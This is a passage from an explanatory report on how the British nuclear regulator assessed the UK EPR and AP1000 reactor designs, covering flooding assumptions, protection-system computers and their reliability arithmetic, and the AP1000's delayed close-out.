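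ONR wanted more confidence than that, and asked for the equivalent studies for Flamanville 3, the EPR that EDF was building in Normandy and the reference design for the British version. Those were not finished either, so ONR raised issue GI-UKEPR-IH-02. During the close-out, EDF and AREVA submitted the French studies, which covered flooding, protected cable routes, breaks in high-energy pipes and internal missiles. ONR found them thorough and confirmed in a letter of 2 November 2012 that the issue was closed.

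These were detailed studies of an actual plant, and much better than a promise to do the work later. But they applied to the UK EPR only where its design matched Flamanville's, and every design change agreed for Britain made the two less similar. ONR acknowledged a similar limit on another issue, about the devices that remove hydrogen from the containment after a severe accident. It accepted that the Flamanville analysis showed the approach was sound, but said the safety case would have to be revisited for the UK EPR at the site-specific stage.

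The French studies also did not show complete separation. ONR concluded that losing more than one train was unlikely, and that where it could happen, the companies had good operational arguments that the loss would be tolerable.

ONR checked some evidence more independently, including EDF and AREVA's analysis of what would happen if a slug of water with too little boron entered the core. Boron in a pressurised water reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction, so such a slug could make the reaction increase rapidly. Most of the ways this could happen arise while the reactor is shut down for maintenance. ONR examined the test rigs the companies had used to validate their computer models of this, and commissioned a contractor to repeat analysis with different computer codes and different analysts. Agreement between two separate calculations is stronger evidence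 than a favourable review of one, because a reviewer can miss an error built into the original model. In response to the issue, the companies also added interlocks to the design, which stop pumps from starting or shut valves in some of the dangerous situations.

### How large a hole should designers assume?

The dispute over internal flooding, GI-UKEPR-IH-03, is the best-documented example of ONR rejecting an argument and getting a different design as a result, outside control and instrumentation. During Step 4, ONR had found that the flooding claims in the safety report did not match the company's own analysis of where water could come from. It asked for a new safety case that began by assuming nobody had tried to stop the flood.

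EDF and AREVA first worked out the largest flood that each water system could cause in each safety-related building on the nuclear island, and compared it with the volume the building could hold. A building's lower levels have watertight barriers, so water below a certain height stays in one division of the plant. If the water could rise higher, it might disable more than one train. Their second task was to find ways of preventing this, such as stronger barriers, automatic valves or action by the operators.

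The results depended on how large a hole the designers assumed. For pipes carrying water at moderate pressure and temperature, and more than 50 mm in diameter, EDF and AREVA assumed a leak with an area of D × t / 4, where D is the diameter of the pipe and t the thickness of its wall. If the pipe breaks completely, the opening is the whole bore, or π × D² / 4. The full break is therefore larger by a factor of

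(π × D² / 4) ÷ (D × t / 4) = π × D / t.

For a pipe 200 mm across with a wall 8 mm thick (figures chosen for illustration), the assumed leak has an area of 400 square millimetres, while a full break has an area of about 31,400, nearly 80 times as large.

The companies defended their assumption by arguing that such pipes were under too little stress to break in two, and that good materials, manufacture and inspection made a break even less credible. The 50 mm threshold came from a workshop of French and German regulators, and International Atomic Energy Agency guidance also allowed designers to assume a leak. ONR's inspector agreed that the international guidance allowed this, but found that it did not satisfy the British assessment principles or ONR's own specialists in structural integrity.

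ONR then told EDF and AREVA by letter that they had to analyse what would happen if a component failed completely, unless they had designated it as high integrity. That designation meant they could show that the chance of gross failure was extremely low. In the analysis, they could use realistic assumptions about the consequences, but could not treat a small leak as a gross failure.

ONR's second objection in the same letter was that EDF and AREVA relied on operators to find and stop some of the floods, and had not properly considered engineered alternatives. ONR concluded that the risk was not yet ALARP. Although it allowed a good deal of other work to move to the site-specific phase, it refused to leave this question until then because the weakness was in the generic design.

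EDF and AREVA submitted a third analysis, this time with full breaks, and found two systems that could threaten more than one train. Their earlier work had already shown a third. All three needed faster action than the design allowed for:

| System and location | Time available | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-fighting water, in the space between the two containment walls | 39 minutes | Staff would have to close six valves by hand | Seven manual valves motorised, four motorised valves added, automatic isolation |
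| Demineralised water, in the same space | 1 hour 9 minutes | Isolation would take about 2 hours 25 minutes | One manual valve motorised, with precautionary isolation when a flood is detected |
| Essential service water, in the safeguard buildings | 36 minutes in the worst case | Local action would be too slow, and the sea supplies unlimited water | New level sensors and alarm, with the pump stopped from the control room |

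The companies compared eight options for the fire-fighting system, including doing nothing, raising vulnerable equipment and fitting double-walled pipes. They scored each for its safety and commercial advantages and disadvantages. These scores alone cannot show that the cost of a rejected option was grossly disproportionate, but ONR's inspector thought the analysis was well structured. In the chosen design, the automatic system waits 20 minutes before isolating the sprinklers, because a false flood signal could otherwise shut them off during a fire and let it spread.

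The essential service water system was a harder case because it carries heat away from safety equipment, and a false signal that automatically isolated it could remove cooling when the plant needed it. Automatic isolation would also complicate the control systems. EDF and AREVA therefore chose an alarm and an operator who could stop the pump, but they acknowledged that a future licensee would have to show that operators could do this reliably in the time available. If the licensee could not show this, automatic action would be needed.

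ONR closed the issue on this basis. In its December 2012 summary report, it told the public that the change would give operators enough time to act. In the full report, published in January 2013, the inspector described this source of flooding as "yet to be fully resolved" and raised an Assessment Finding to make sure the licensee dealt with it. The technical judgement is defensible, since either option would make the plant safer than before and the licensee would have better information to choose between them. But a reader who had only the closure letter and the summary when ONR signed the DAC would have thought the issue was settled.

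The inspector raised two more findings. One requires the licensee to justify the safety classification of the systems that automatically isolate a flood. The other requires it to assume full breaks in the site-specific safety case, so that the licensee cannot go back to assuming the smaller leak in a later document.

### Changes to the pool, the buildings and the power supplies

Used fuel remains hot and highly radioactive for years, and the water in the spent fuel pool cools it and shields workers from its radiation. This water could escape from the UK EPR's pool and neighbouring compartments through several openings for pipes, drains, access doors and the tube that brings fuel from the reactor. The pit where operators load fuel into transport casks had a large opening in its base. In Step 4, before the Fukushima accident, ONR found that EDF and AREVA had no adequate safety case for all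 these areas, and it recorded this as issue GI-UKEPR-FS-03.

EDF and AREVA analysed what would happen if the cooling failed or an opening leaked, including how operators would move a fuel assembly stranded in mid-transfer. They then removed some of the openings, including access doors in several compartments, and added covers to drain lines and a second containment around the transfer tube. Under new procedures, operators must keep the gate between the pool and the cask pit closed whenever the cover of the pit's opening is off. The companies also raised the safety class of the cooling and water supply systems, which must therefore meet stricter standards of design, manufacture and maintenance.

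These measures differ in strength. A door that has been removed cannot leak, and nobody needs to maintain it or remember to shut it. A cover can fail, and a procedure depends on people following it. A higher safety class improves the equipment only if the licensee and its suppliers apply the stricter standards.

For GI-UKEPR-FS-05, EDF and AREVA had to show that the plant could survive losing the support systems that its main safety systems need to work properly: electrical power, ventilation, compressed air, nitrogen and the chain of cooling water. ONR had found no design basis safety case for such failures, meaning no analysis showing that the plant was designed to withstand them. The companies examined partial and complete failure of each system and found many weaknesses.

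The designers moved pumps and valves on to different electrical supplies, so that a single fault would disable fewer of them. They added a back-up supply for the emergency boron system and designed new air conditioning for the main control room. They also raised the class of much of the cooling and ventilation equipment in the safeguard buildings. To make room for some of this, they added a storey to two of those buildings.

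The extra storey is perhaps the clearest benefit of assessing a reactor before it is built, but ONR had accepted the change only in outline. It said the modifications for this issue needed "significant further development", which was best left to detailed design.

GI-UKEPR-CC-03, the issue on Fukushima, was open-ended from the start. ONR's *Step 4 Cross-cutting Topics Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™* (2011) requires the companies to show how they "will be taking account" of the lessons. The companies reviewed how the plant would stand up to earthquakes and floods, how it would cope without power or cooling, and how operators would manage a severe accident. These reviews led to 16 improvements, which the companies grouped into five design changes. They improved the flood protection of the emergency electrical supplies and made the supplies last longer. They also added connection points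 for mobile generators and pumps, and instruments to monitor the fuel pool in a severe accident.

Here too, some of the most important protection was outside the generic design. ONR noted that the most important factor in a flood is the height of the reactor's platform, which depends on the site. Engineers on other EPR projects were still considering further options, and ONR asked future licensees to look at them. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* divides the post-Fukushima modifications into those within the scope of GDA and those outside it. ONR could close the issue because it had asked for a response to the accident that was adequate for a generic design, and it received one.

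### Methods for a future licensee

When ONR closed an issue because it had agreed a method, it knew how the work would be done but not what the result would be. This was unavoidable for the foundations, because the way a building shakes in an earthquake depends on the ground beneath it and the generic design was not tied to a site. Flamanville stands on very hard ground, so EDF and AREVA tested the generic design against a range of ground types and set out how a licensee should adapt the analysis to its own site. ONR would then check that the real site was within the range.

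The case for waiting was weaker for the issue on safety classification, GI-UKEPR-CC-01. Designers rank each safety function by importance, then give the equipment that performs it a matching class. At the end of Step 4, ONR wanted EDF and AREVA to do more within GDA to apply their method "throughout the UK EPR design". The companies applied it to whole systems for civil structures, electrical systems and control and instrumentation. For most mechanical systems, they used a different approach, classifying smaller groups of equipment, and demonstrated it on two examples.

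ONR accepted the two examples and left the licensee to apply the method to all the other systems. ONR had noticed that the rules could sometimes produce lower mechanical design requirements than earlier reactors had, so the licensee would have to confirm that the results were acceptable for those other systems too.

This looks like less than ONR had asked for. But ONR had said in 2011 that a full application needed information from suppliers and manufacturers, which was beyond the scope of GDA, and it had already raised an Assessment Finding requiring the licensee to complete the work. The issue also led EDF and AREVA to raise the class of several important systems, which was a real improvement. Still, two examples chosen by the designer are weak evidence for a whole plant. Most of the assurance would have to come from the licensee's later work and from ONR's willingness to reject it.

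ONR also relied on a forecast to close the issue on fracture. Late in the year, it became clear that EDF and AREVA would have to claim high integrity for the main steam isolation valves as well, which shut off the pipes carrying steam from the reactor building. The companies did not have the detailed evidence, but ONR was satisfied that they could make the case in principle, so it closed the issue and let the evidence wait for the site-specific phase. ONR had issued the interim DAC on a similar judgement about what the companies would be able to show, but this time no GDA Issue remained to hold up construction until they had shown it.

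## How was the dispute over the EPR's computer-based protection systems settled?

On 16 April 2009, during Step 3, HSE set out its main objection to the UK EPR's control and instrumentation (C&I) in a letter to EDF and AREVA. It raised the objection as a Regulatory Issue, a formal warning that a problem might stop the design from getting through GDA. Some of the six GDA Issues on C&I later developed from this one. In the letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), the inspectors judged the arrangement of the reactor's computers "overly complex" and thought the companies' reliability claims for them would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to substantiate.

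### A claim of one failure in a billion

C&I systems run a reactor in normal operation and shut it down when something goes wrong. Most of the UK EPR's systems ran on two platforms, which are families of standard hardware and software used to build particular systems. Teleperm XS ran the Protection System, which shuts down the reactor and starts the emergency equipment. SPPA-T2000, a Siemens product, ran most of the ordinary controls and the operators' main screens. It also ran a second set of protective functions in case the Protection System failed. The same company had originally developed both platforms.

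EDF and AREVA claimed that the probability of a protection system failing when the plant needed it was 1 in 100,000 for Teleperm XS and 1 in 10,000 for SPPA-T2000. The standards and guidance that HSE cited, including advice to the French regulator, set 1 in 10,000 as the lowest probability that could be claimed. The Teleperm XS figure was ten times lower than this. The SPPA-T2000 figure was at the limit, although, as far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed the platform to the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems.

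Together, the two claims implied a one in a billion chance that both systems would fail on the same occasion. The equivalent claim for Sizewell B was 1 in 10 million for the most frequent faults, and its second protection system used hardware logic rather than a computer. EDF and AREVA could not simply claim lower reliability, because their own sensitivity study indicated that more credible values would bring the plant's estimated risk close to or above the level that HSE regards as unacceptable.

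HSE also objected to the connections between systems. In British practice, a system in Class 1, the highest safety class, may send information to lower-class systems but does not take instructions from them. In the UK EPR, lower-class systems could send the Protection System signals that permitted, vetoed or reset its actions, so a fault in a less carefully built computer might have interfered with an emergency shutdown. The control room had no Class 1 displays or manual controls. Operators would normally have used Class 3 screens and switched to a higher-class panel only if those failed.

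The letter came with 18 actions and a deadline of the end of August 2009. HSE was willing to accept a conceptual solution by then, provided the companies committed to a detailed one during Step 4. One action was to review whether a hardware-based backup was reasonably practicable. The design of the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already included one, and the Finnish and American versions both had a Class 1 display. This put EDF and AREVA in a weak position under the ALARP test, because it is hard to call a measure grossly disproportionate when the same vendor is fitting it to the same reactor elsewhere.

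### What the French and Finnish regulators said

The Finnish regulator, STUK, first raised queries about the EPR's C&I in December 2008, and the French regulator, ASN, asked its questions in October 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The three regulators then published a common objection, ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They wrote that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" because its control and safety systems were so heavily interconnected. A safety system has to protect the plant when a control system fails, so the same fault must not disable both.

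AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR. The regulators had indeed not called the reactor dangerous, but they could not accept a protection system whose independence nobody had demonstrated. ASN had gone further in a letter to EDF. According to a rough translation by the campaign group WISE International, ASN saw "no acquired certainty" that EDF could demonstrate safety with the existing architecture, and it asked EDF to start examining other designs in parallel.

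The joint objection did not lead to a single design. In the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), the British, French, Finnish, Swedish and Chinese regulators recalled that they had at first thought the EPR was a standard design. They then found that its C&I differed between countries, notably in the backup systems and safety classes. National rules explained part of this, and customers' and designers' preferences explained some of the rest. One regulator's acceptance of an EPR's C&I was therefore limited evidence about another country's version.

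The regulators also conceded that there is no objective definition of complexity, so HSE could not have supported its judgement of "overly complex" with a measurement. Its objection to the reliability claims was easier to test because it concerned numbers.

### Why a second computer adds less than it seems

The probability that two systems both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*:

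P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the failures are independent, the second factor is simply the second system's ordinary failure probability. With the companies' original claims, this gives

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 billion.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables both systems. It might be a mistake in a shared specification, a faulty sensor that feeds both, or a technician who calibrates both wrongly. Suppose that 1 in 100 failures of Teleperm XS has a cause that also disables SPPA-T2000 (a figure chosen for illustration). The second factor is then about 1/100 + 1/10,000, or roughly 0.0101, and the result is

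1/100,000 × 0.0101 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

The pair is now a hundred times less reliable, although neither system has become worse. Making SPPA-T2000 ten times more reliable against its own faults would reduce the combined failure probability by only about 1 per cent, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

This is why HSE asked many questions about diversity, meaning differences between two systems that make it unlikely that one cause will make both fail. HSE's contractor looked for differences in equipment, software, input signals, specifications, physical location and methods of checking. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* records the contractor's conclusion that the companies had not shown enough of them.

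### A backup without software

EDF and AREVA responded by agreeing to change the architecture. They would make network communication one-way, from the Protection System to lower-class systems, justify any exceptions case by case, and provide Class 1 displays and manual controls. They also lowered their reliability claims to a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for Teleperm XS and 1 in 100 for SPPA-T2000, and added a third system, the Non-Computerised Safety System, with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

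If all three systems fail independently, the new claims multiply to one in a billion, as before. The gain appears only when the computers share faults. The table compares the two designs under three assumptions about the computers. In every case, the backup fails independently of them. The calculations are illustrative and do not come from the companies' safety case.

| Assumption about the two computer platforms | Original design: both fail | Revised design: all three fail |
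|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 100 Teleperm XS failures also disables SPPA-T2000 | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| Every Teleperm XS failure also disables SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

In the last row, the revised design still reaches the Sizewell B figure even though the second computer adds nothing to the protection. The backup achieves this with a claim of only 1 in 1,000 because it does not share the computers' software. This is a much sounder basis for a safety case than two very high claims and an assumption of independence, since both of the new figures it needs are within the normal limits.

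The backup uses relatively simple electronics and performs only the functions the plant needs if both computer platforms fail. Each automatic function runs in four divisions of the plant and takes effect when any two of them signal for it, so one false signal cannot trigger it and the failure of two divisions cannot block it. After 30 minutes, operators can also use manual controls wired directly to the electrical switchgear. The underlying platform is UNICORN, according to EDF Energy's copy of the safety report.

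The calculation depends heavily on the backup being separate. If all three systems shared a sensor that failed once in 100,000 demands, the combination would fail at least that often, however reliable the electronics behind it were. Under GI-UKEPR-CI-06, ONR therefore required a detailed justification for every component that served more than one line of protection. The companies proposed different types of module for processing sensor signals and for controlling the equipment the systems operate.

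The regulators in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme later warned against presuming that an extra safety system always makes a plant safer. In their experience, most common-cause faults in safety systems came from incorrect maintenance or calibration, and few from design. An extra system needs extra maintenance and calibration, which creates more chances for such errors. The argument for a backup to two related computer platforms still stands, because HSE's main worry there was a shared design fault. But the regulators' experience means the backup also had to be simple for the operator to maintain and calibrate.

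### From Regulatory Issue to GDA Issue

HSE closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, Nuclear Engineering International reported. According to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*, HSE told the companies they had dealt with most of the key actions. It downgraded the rest to a Regulatory Observation, a lower category of finding that does not necessarily threaten a DAC. HSE warned that the remaining work was "still very challenging" and expected detailed design information to settle it in 6 to 18 months. An AREVA executive welcomed the closure of "the only main issue relating to the EPR reactor".

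Thirteen months later, the interim DAC listed six C&I issues, including "Absence of Adequate C&I Architecture", which ONR described as the continuing actions from the Regulatory Issue. HSE had closed the Regulatory Issue because the companies had agreed on a solution in principle, but much of the design work was still to come. The unfinished work was first a Regulatory Issue, then a Regulatory Observation and finally a GDA Issue. ONR closed the GDA Issue about two years after the announcement of November 2010, which on its own would have suggested that the dispute was already over.

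Another of the six issues covered the design information for the backup. The rest concerned independent checks on the Protection System, the structure of the C&I safety case, instruments with built-in software, and an outdated description of SPPA-T2000.

### The two legs of a software safety case

A pump can wear out, but software does not. It fails because someone made a mistake in specifying, writing or modifying it, and the mistake can stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs exposes it. In Britain, good practice for a complex Class 1 system is to support the safety case with two kinds of evidence, which inspectors call its legs:

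- **Production excellence** is evidence that the developers worked to high standards throughout, from the specification to their own final tests.
- **Independent confidence building** is evidence from checks on the product that do not rely on the developers' own assurance.

Either kind of evidence would be weak by itself. Careful development reduces mistakes but does not show how many remain, and independent checks examine the actual software but can cover only part of what it might do.

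At the end of Step 4, ONR found that the case for the Protection System rested largely on production excellence and that the companies had no plan for independent confidence building. EDF and AREVA replied that the methods for this were not mature enough. ONR used GI-UKEPR-CI-02 to have the companies test the methods in pilot studies, which would also give them the information to plan a full programme.

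One pilot concerned statistical testing, in which testers subject the system to a large number of simulated demands and count its failures. The companies studied how well this would work and how much it would cost.

Another concerned formal static analysis, in which analysts express the software's requirements as mathematical statements and check the program against them without running it. This helps because no one can test every possible combination of inputs to a complex program. The companies piloted the method on some of the more complex and challenging parts of the specification.

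They also looked at errors that could enter after the program was written. A compiler and related tools turn the program into the binary code that the computer runs, and a fault in these tools could make the binary code differ from the reviewed program. The companies showed that it was feasible to translate the binary code back into the original language with different algorithms, then compare the two versions for differences that could indicate a fault.

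The pilots showed that the methods could work, and EDF and AREVA agreed to a full programme. It would comprise around 50,000 tests, including statistical tests on one configuration of the Protection System, compiler validation and static analysis. ONR acknowledged that statistical testing and some of the other techniques were still being researched and that the licensee would have to keep the programme under review. The companies' doubts about the methods' maturity therefore had some basis, but they were a better reason to try the methods out than to have no plan.

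### What a run without failures can prove

Statistical testing can support a reliability claim directly, and the number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each demand. The chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a clean run is to support the claim that the failure probability is no higher than p, it must be long enough to be unlikely for a system that only just misses the claim. For a confidence level C, the condition is (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives

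n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a claim of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000. A system that failed once in 10,000 demands would pass that many tests in a row only 5% of the time. The table gives rounded figures for other claims.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
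| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

EDF and AREVA's original claim for Teleperm XS would have required ten times as many tests as the reduced claim. Directly testing the combined claim of one in a billion would take about three billion tests. Nobody could run that many, so any such claim has to rely on an argument about diversity.

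The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which means among other things that the testers return the system to a proper starting state each time. They must also choose simulated demands that reflect those the plant would really produce. Even if the system passes every test, that is little evidence of how it would handle a type of accident the testers never thought of. The testers also need to know the correct response for every test, or they might count a failure as a success.

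Finally, the software has to stay the same throughout testing. If one test failed, supporting the same claim at 95% confidence would take about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. If the programmers then corrected the fault, the earlier results would apply only to the old version.

The agreed 50,000 tests include other kinds of check besides statistical tests, so comparing the total with these figures does not show that the programme would support a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. ONR's summary report gives only the total, not the number of statistical tests or their confidence level. ONR was satisfied that the statistical tests would exercise the Protection System in representative conditions and that the package as a whole would support the companies' claims.

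### An obsolete platform and hidden computers

The GDA submissions described a version of SPPA-T2000 that used Siemens S5 technology. By the end of Step 4, ONR had established that this version was obsolete and that any EPR in Britain would use its successor, S7. The safety case therefore covered equipment that no one planned to install. This was a side effect of freezing the design for assessment, since electronics suppliers continue to change their products during that time.

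For GI-UKEPR-CI-05, EDF and AREVA submitted 14 documents on the change. ONR reviewed a sample of the material on software development, hardware reliability and response times. It accepted the companies' claims that the software development processes were essentially unchanged and that the new version did not affect safety. It also found that the companies had used the same hardware reliability method for both versions and that S7 was likely to meet its reliability targets.

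New software can contain new mistakes even when the process that produced it has not changed. Still, the earlier decision to cut the platform's reliability claim from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 made this judgement much easier to defend. At 1 in 10,000, the judgement would have relied far more on evidence that the companies had gathered for the old version.

GI-UKEPR-CI-04 concerned smart devices, such as sensors and valves with their own software. These appear throughout the plant, including in cooling, ventilation and electrical systems not usually thought of as computerised. Reactor vendors usually buy them from industrial suppliers, who may be reluctant to reveal commercially valuable design details. If several lines of protection used the same device, its software could be a common cause of failure. A smart sensor could also introduce software into a backup that was meant to have none.

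EDF and AREVA wanted to leave the subject out of GDA because they considered it too detailed. ONR agreed to wait for many of the details but insisted on a method for justifying these devices, because it knew from operating reactors that justifying them takes a long time. The companies tried their method on a Class 2 chart recorder and a Class 1 temperature transmitter. They submitted qualification reports for the recorder but only progress reports for the transmitter, so there was less evidence for the more important device.

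### What ONR had seen when it closed the issues

ONR closed all six issues in 2012, using the same procedure as for the other issues. The table separates the main evidence ONR had by then from what the companies or a future licensee still had to produce.

| Issue | Evidence at closure | Evidence still to come |
|---|---|---|
| CI-01: backup system | Specification, list of functions, quality plans and preliminary reliability figures | Detailed design, factory tests and final safety case |
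| CI-02: independent checks | Pilot studies and an agreed programme | Results of the full programme |
| CI-03: structure of the safety case | 6 high-level and 40 key claims, each with arguments and links to evidence | Evidence from the detailed UK design |
| CI-04: smart devices | A method and trials on two devices | Statistical testing and justifications for the plant's actual devices |
| CI-05: SPPA-T2000 | Comparison of the two versions, with reliability and response-time studies | Final safety case for the systems as built |
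| CI-06: architecture | Agreed changes, a method for showing diversity and some detailed examples | Full analysis for the site-specific design |

For the backup, EDF and AREVA supplied a "basis of safety case", which ONR described as a specification for the final one. Nobody could complete the final version until the first system had gone through its factory tests. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) explains that the detailed design of the backup and its verification were outside the scope of GDA. ONR took some reassurance from AREVA's existing use of the underlying technology in other applications.

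The architecture was more settled. The companies removed some of the hardwired links into the Protection System. They could not remove two that connected equipment for periodic testing, so they proposed other measures to stop these from interfering with the system's operation. They also defined the Class 1 displays and controls for the main control room and the remote shutdown station. ONR concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the architecture would need no significant changes in the site-specific phase.

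This confidence seems better founded than ONR's claim about the software. ONR wrote that the two legs together "will ensure" a very low likelihood of an error remaining in any future protection system based on Teleperm XS. The companies had then agreed to most of the independent checks but had not carried them out. The application code, which defines how the platform protects this particular reactor, was not available for the British design, so inspectors looked at samples from Flamanville 3.

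ONR could hardly have demanded test results for a program that did not exist. Waiting for the program would have defeated much of the purpose of assessing a design before construction, and the backup limited the harm that a bad result could do. In the full report of March 2013, three months after the DAC, the inspector acknowledged that a lack of detailed information had restricted parts of the assessment because the detailed design had not yet begun. He raised Assessment Findings to obtain what was missing. When the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme issued its common positions in May 2020, the application software was still not available for ONR to review.

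## Why did the AP1000's 51 issues stay open for more than five years?

Westinghouse paused its British work for about half the time the issues were open. It stopped in December 2011, when ONR issued the interim DAC, and returned in June 2014. It then needed about half a year to remobilise and a little over two years for the technical work. ONR confirmed the final DAC on 24 March 2017, five years and three months after the interim one.

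### Waiting for a customer

Westinghouse said in 2011 that it would leave some of the remaining work until a British utility chose its reactor. If it had continued, the company would have had to pay ONR's fees and its own engineers with no sale in prospect. EDF and AREVA, by contrast, already had a customer, NNB GenCo.

The lack of a customer also held back the engineering. According to the inspector responsible for the safety report issue in ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017), Westinghouse would not start detailed design of Britain-only changes until it had a British customer and an agreed programme. It kept to this policy after the restart. The safety report could therefore describe and rely on a Britain-only feature while the system's specifications still described the standard plant.

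The customer turned out to be NuGen, which planned three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria and hoped to run them from 2024. *AP1000® Plant United Kingdom Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Closeout Efforts*, by Friedman, Iddings and colleagues at Westinghouse (2017), describes the company's work with the regulators as preparation for Moorside.

Technical work began in January 2015. In March the regulators published new resolution plans for all 51 issues, announced in ONR's *Revised resolution plans for Westinghouse AP1000 design published*. Westinghouse had replaced every plan that ONR had found credible in 2011, although the interim certificates did not require it to. It was aiming to finish in early 2017, but ONR warned that this depended on high-quality documents arriving on time.

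### Two years of work and five months of closures

ONR spent almost 6,000 working days on the close-out, about a fifth of its total effort on the AP1000. The table compares this effort with the UK EPR's close-out.

| | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA Issues | 31 | 51 |
| Documents submitted | About 450 | About 600 |
| Formal questions from ONR | 165 | About 500 |
| ONR's reported cost | £7.5 million | £11.5 million |
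| Contracts with outside specialists | 16, worth £1.1 million | 14, worth £2.47 million |

Westinghouse sent fewer documents per issue than EDF and AREVA had, but ONR asked it nearly twice as many questions per issue. Some of these questions were requests for more documents. In civil engineering, for example, Westinghouse's first submissions were mostly "signpost" documents that pointed to other material, which inspectors then had to request through the formal system.

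ONR did not formally close any issue in the first 21 months of technical work, then closed all 51 between 14 October 2016 and 21 March 2017. This clustering could reflect a rush to meet the early 2017 target, a change in ONR's procedure, or both. ONR had closed the EPR's issues by letter and published most of the reasoning later. For the AP1000, a panel of GDA managers first agreed to close an issue in principle, and ONR formally closed it only after approving the final assessment report. Writing up an assessment had taken some months on the EPR, so the new rule would have pushed formal closures towards the end even if inspectors had settled the technical questions much earlier. ONR's summary report does not give the dates of the agreements in principle, which would show when those questions were settled.

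The way ONR did the work is better evidence of deadline pressure. Westinghouse expected ONR to formally assess each draft chapter of the safety report within three months, but the inspectors were too busy closing technical issues to do so. They were also too busy to review the finished report as a whole. In civil engineering, the documents were more numerous and longer than ONR had predicted, which affected how much of the material its inspectors assessed.

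Westinghouse had to deliver an updated master list of submissions to close the document issue. By ONR's own dates, ONR received the final list on 23 March 2017, two days after the last issue closed and one day before the DAC. The inspector had checked a draft from January, so ONR may have closed the issue on that basis.

The reporting rule therefore explains much of the bunching, and the deadline probably limited what inspectors had time to examine.

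### A safety report that nobody reviewed as a whole

The AP1000's safety report had been weak from the beginning. Westinghouse's first version for GDA, submitted in December 2008, mostly referred to other documents, especially a European edition of a design document written for the American regulator. In 2009 ONR reminded the company that neither the European nor the American edition dealt with British requirements and asked it to argue that the plant's risks were ALARP. The version used for the interim DAC still relied too heavily on the European edition, and GI-AP1000-CC-02 required Westinghouse to produce an adequate safety report.

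Westinghouse abandoned the European document and rewrote the safety report's 28 chapters around the British case. By May 2016 it had submitted first drafts of all the chapters that needed technical revision. ONR's inspectors then answered 14 questions about each chapter in their field, marking each answer red, amber or green. Every chapter but one received at least one red. ONR converted the colours into numbers, which gave the report an overall score of 42%, and told Westinghouse in July that "considerable improvement will be necessary". The worst shortfalls were in internal hazards, control and instrumentation, and reactor chemistry. Westinghouse, which had until December to finish, replied that it was already dealing with many of the criticisms.

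Some of the technical chapters went through five drafts. By early 2017 none of ONR's specialists wanted to reject a chapter, although some were more satisfied than others. But nobody at ONR had reviewed the complete report, and the inspector called the decision to accept it "a matter of balanced judgement". The inspector relied on the specialists' views of the chapters they had reviewed, the work done on the other issues, Westinghouse's quality control, and two "road maps" that showed where the company had taken account of ONR's earlier comments and design changes.

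The road maps were weak support because ONR had never examined the first one in detail, and the inspector wrote in the same report that no conclusions about its accuracy were possible. The other grounds were better, but they do not fully replace a review of the whole. For example, a chapter on accidents might assume that operators have an hour to act, while a chapter on flooding allows only half an hour. Two specialists, each reviewing one chapter, could find both acceptable without noticing the conflict.

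ONR left part of this work to a future licensee, which would have to review the report thoroughly and ensure that its site-specific version kept all the commitments made during GDA. The inspector also suggested that the licensee consider making "extensive use" of ONR's usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. ONR recorded this as a minor shortfall, which does not require action.

### Walls of steel and concrete

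Many of the AP1000's internal walls and floors are prefabricated modules, in which concrete fills the space between steel plates. ONR had made the modules a Regulatory Issue at the end of Step 3, so Westinghouse had known about the problem for two years by the time GI-AP1000-CE-01 appeared on the interim list.

The regulators' first complaint was that the design was not described in one place. According to Westinghouse's *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-CE-01*, the existing material ranged from high-level documents to answers to individual questions. ONR also wanted better evidence that the modules could resist shear forces, heat and fire, had strong enough connections, and would remain reliable over the life of the plant.

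Westinghouse supplied a single summary of the design with a map of the supporting documents, and calculations on strength, temperature and reliability. According to ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000® reactor* (2017), inspectors and their contractors reviewed most of this material broadly and examined a few critical parts in depth. The evidence on fire arrived late because the original resolution plan had not covered everything the issue required. ONR and Westinghouse confirmed the full requirement only in July 2016, more than four years after ONR had accepted that plan as credible.

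When ONR closed the issue, it still had doubts about the strength of one section of wall. Westinghouse had calculated a shear force of 102.7 kips across the wall's thickness (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). To show that the wall could carry this, it used an American design rule that allows extra strength for some deep members. ONR thought the rule would apply if water pressure caused most of the force, but water accounted for only about 21 kips, and most of the rest probably came from earthquakes. Without the rule, the wall's calculated strength was 45.5, less than half the force on it. (ONR prints this last figure in a unit of stress but compares it directly with the force.)

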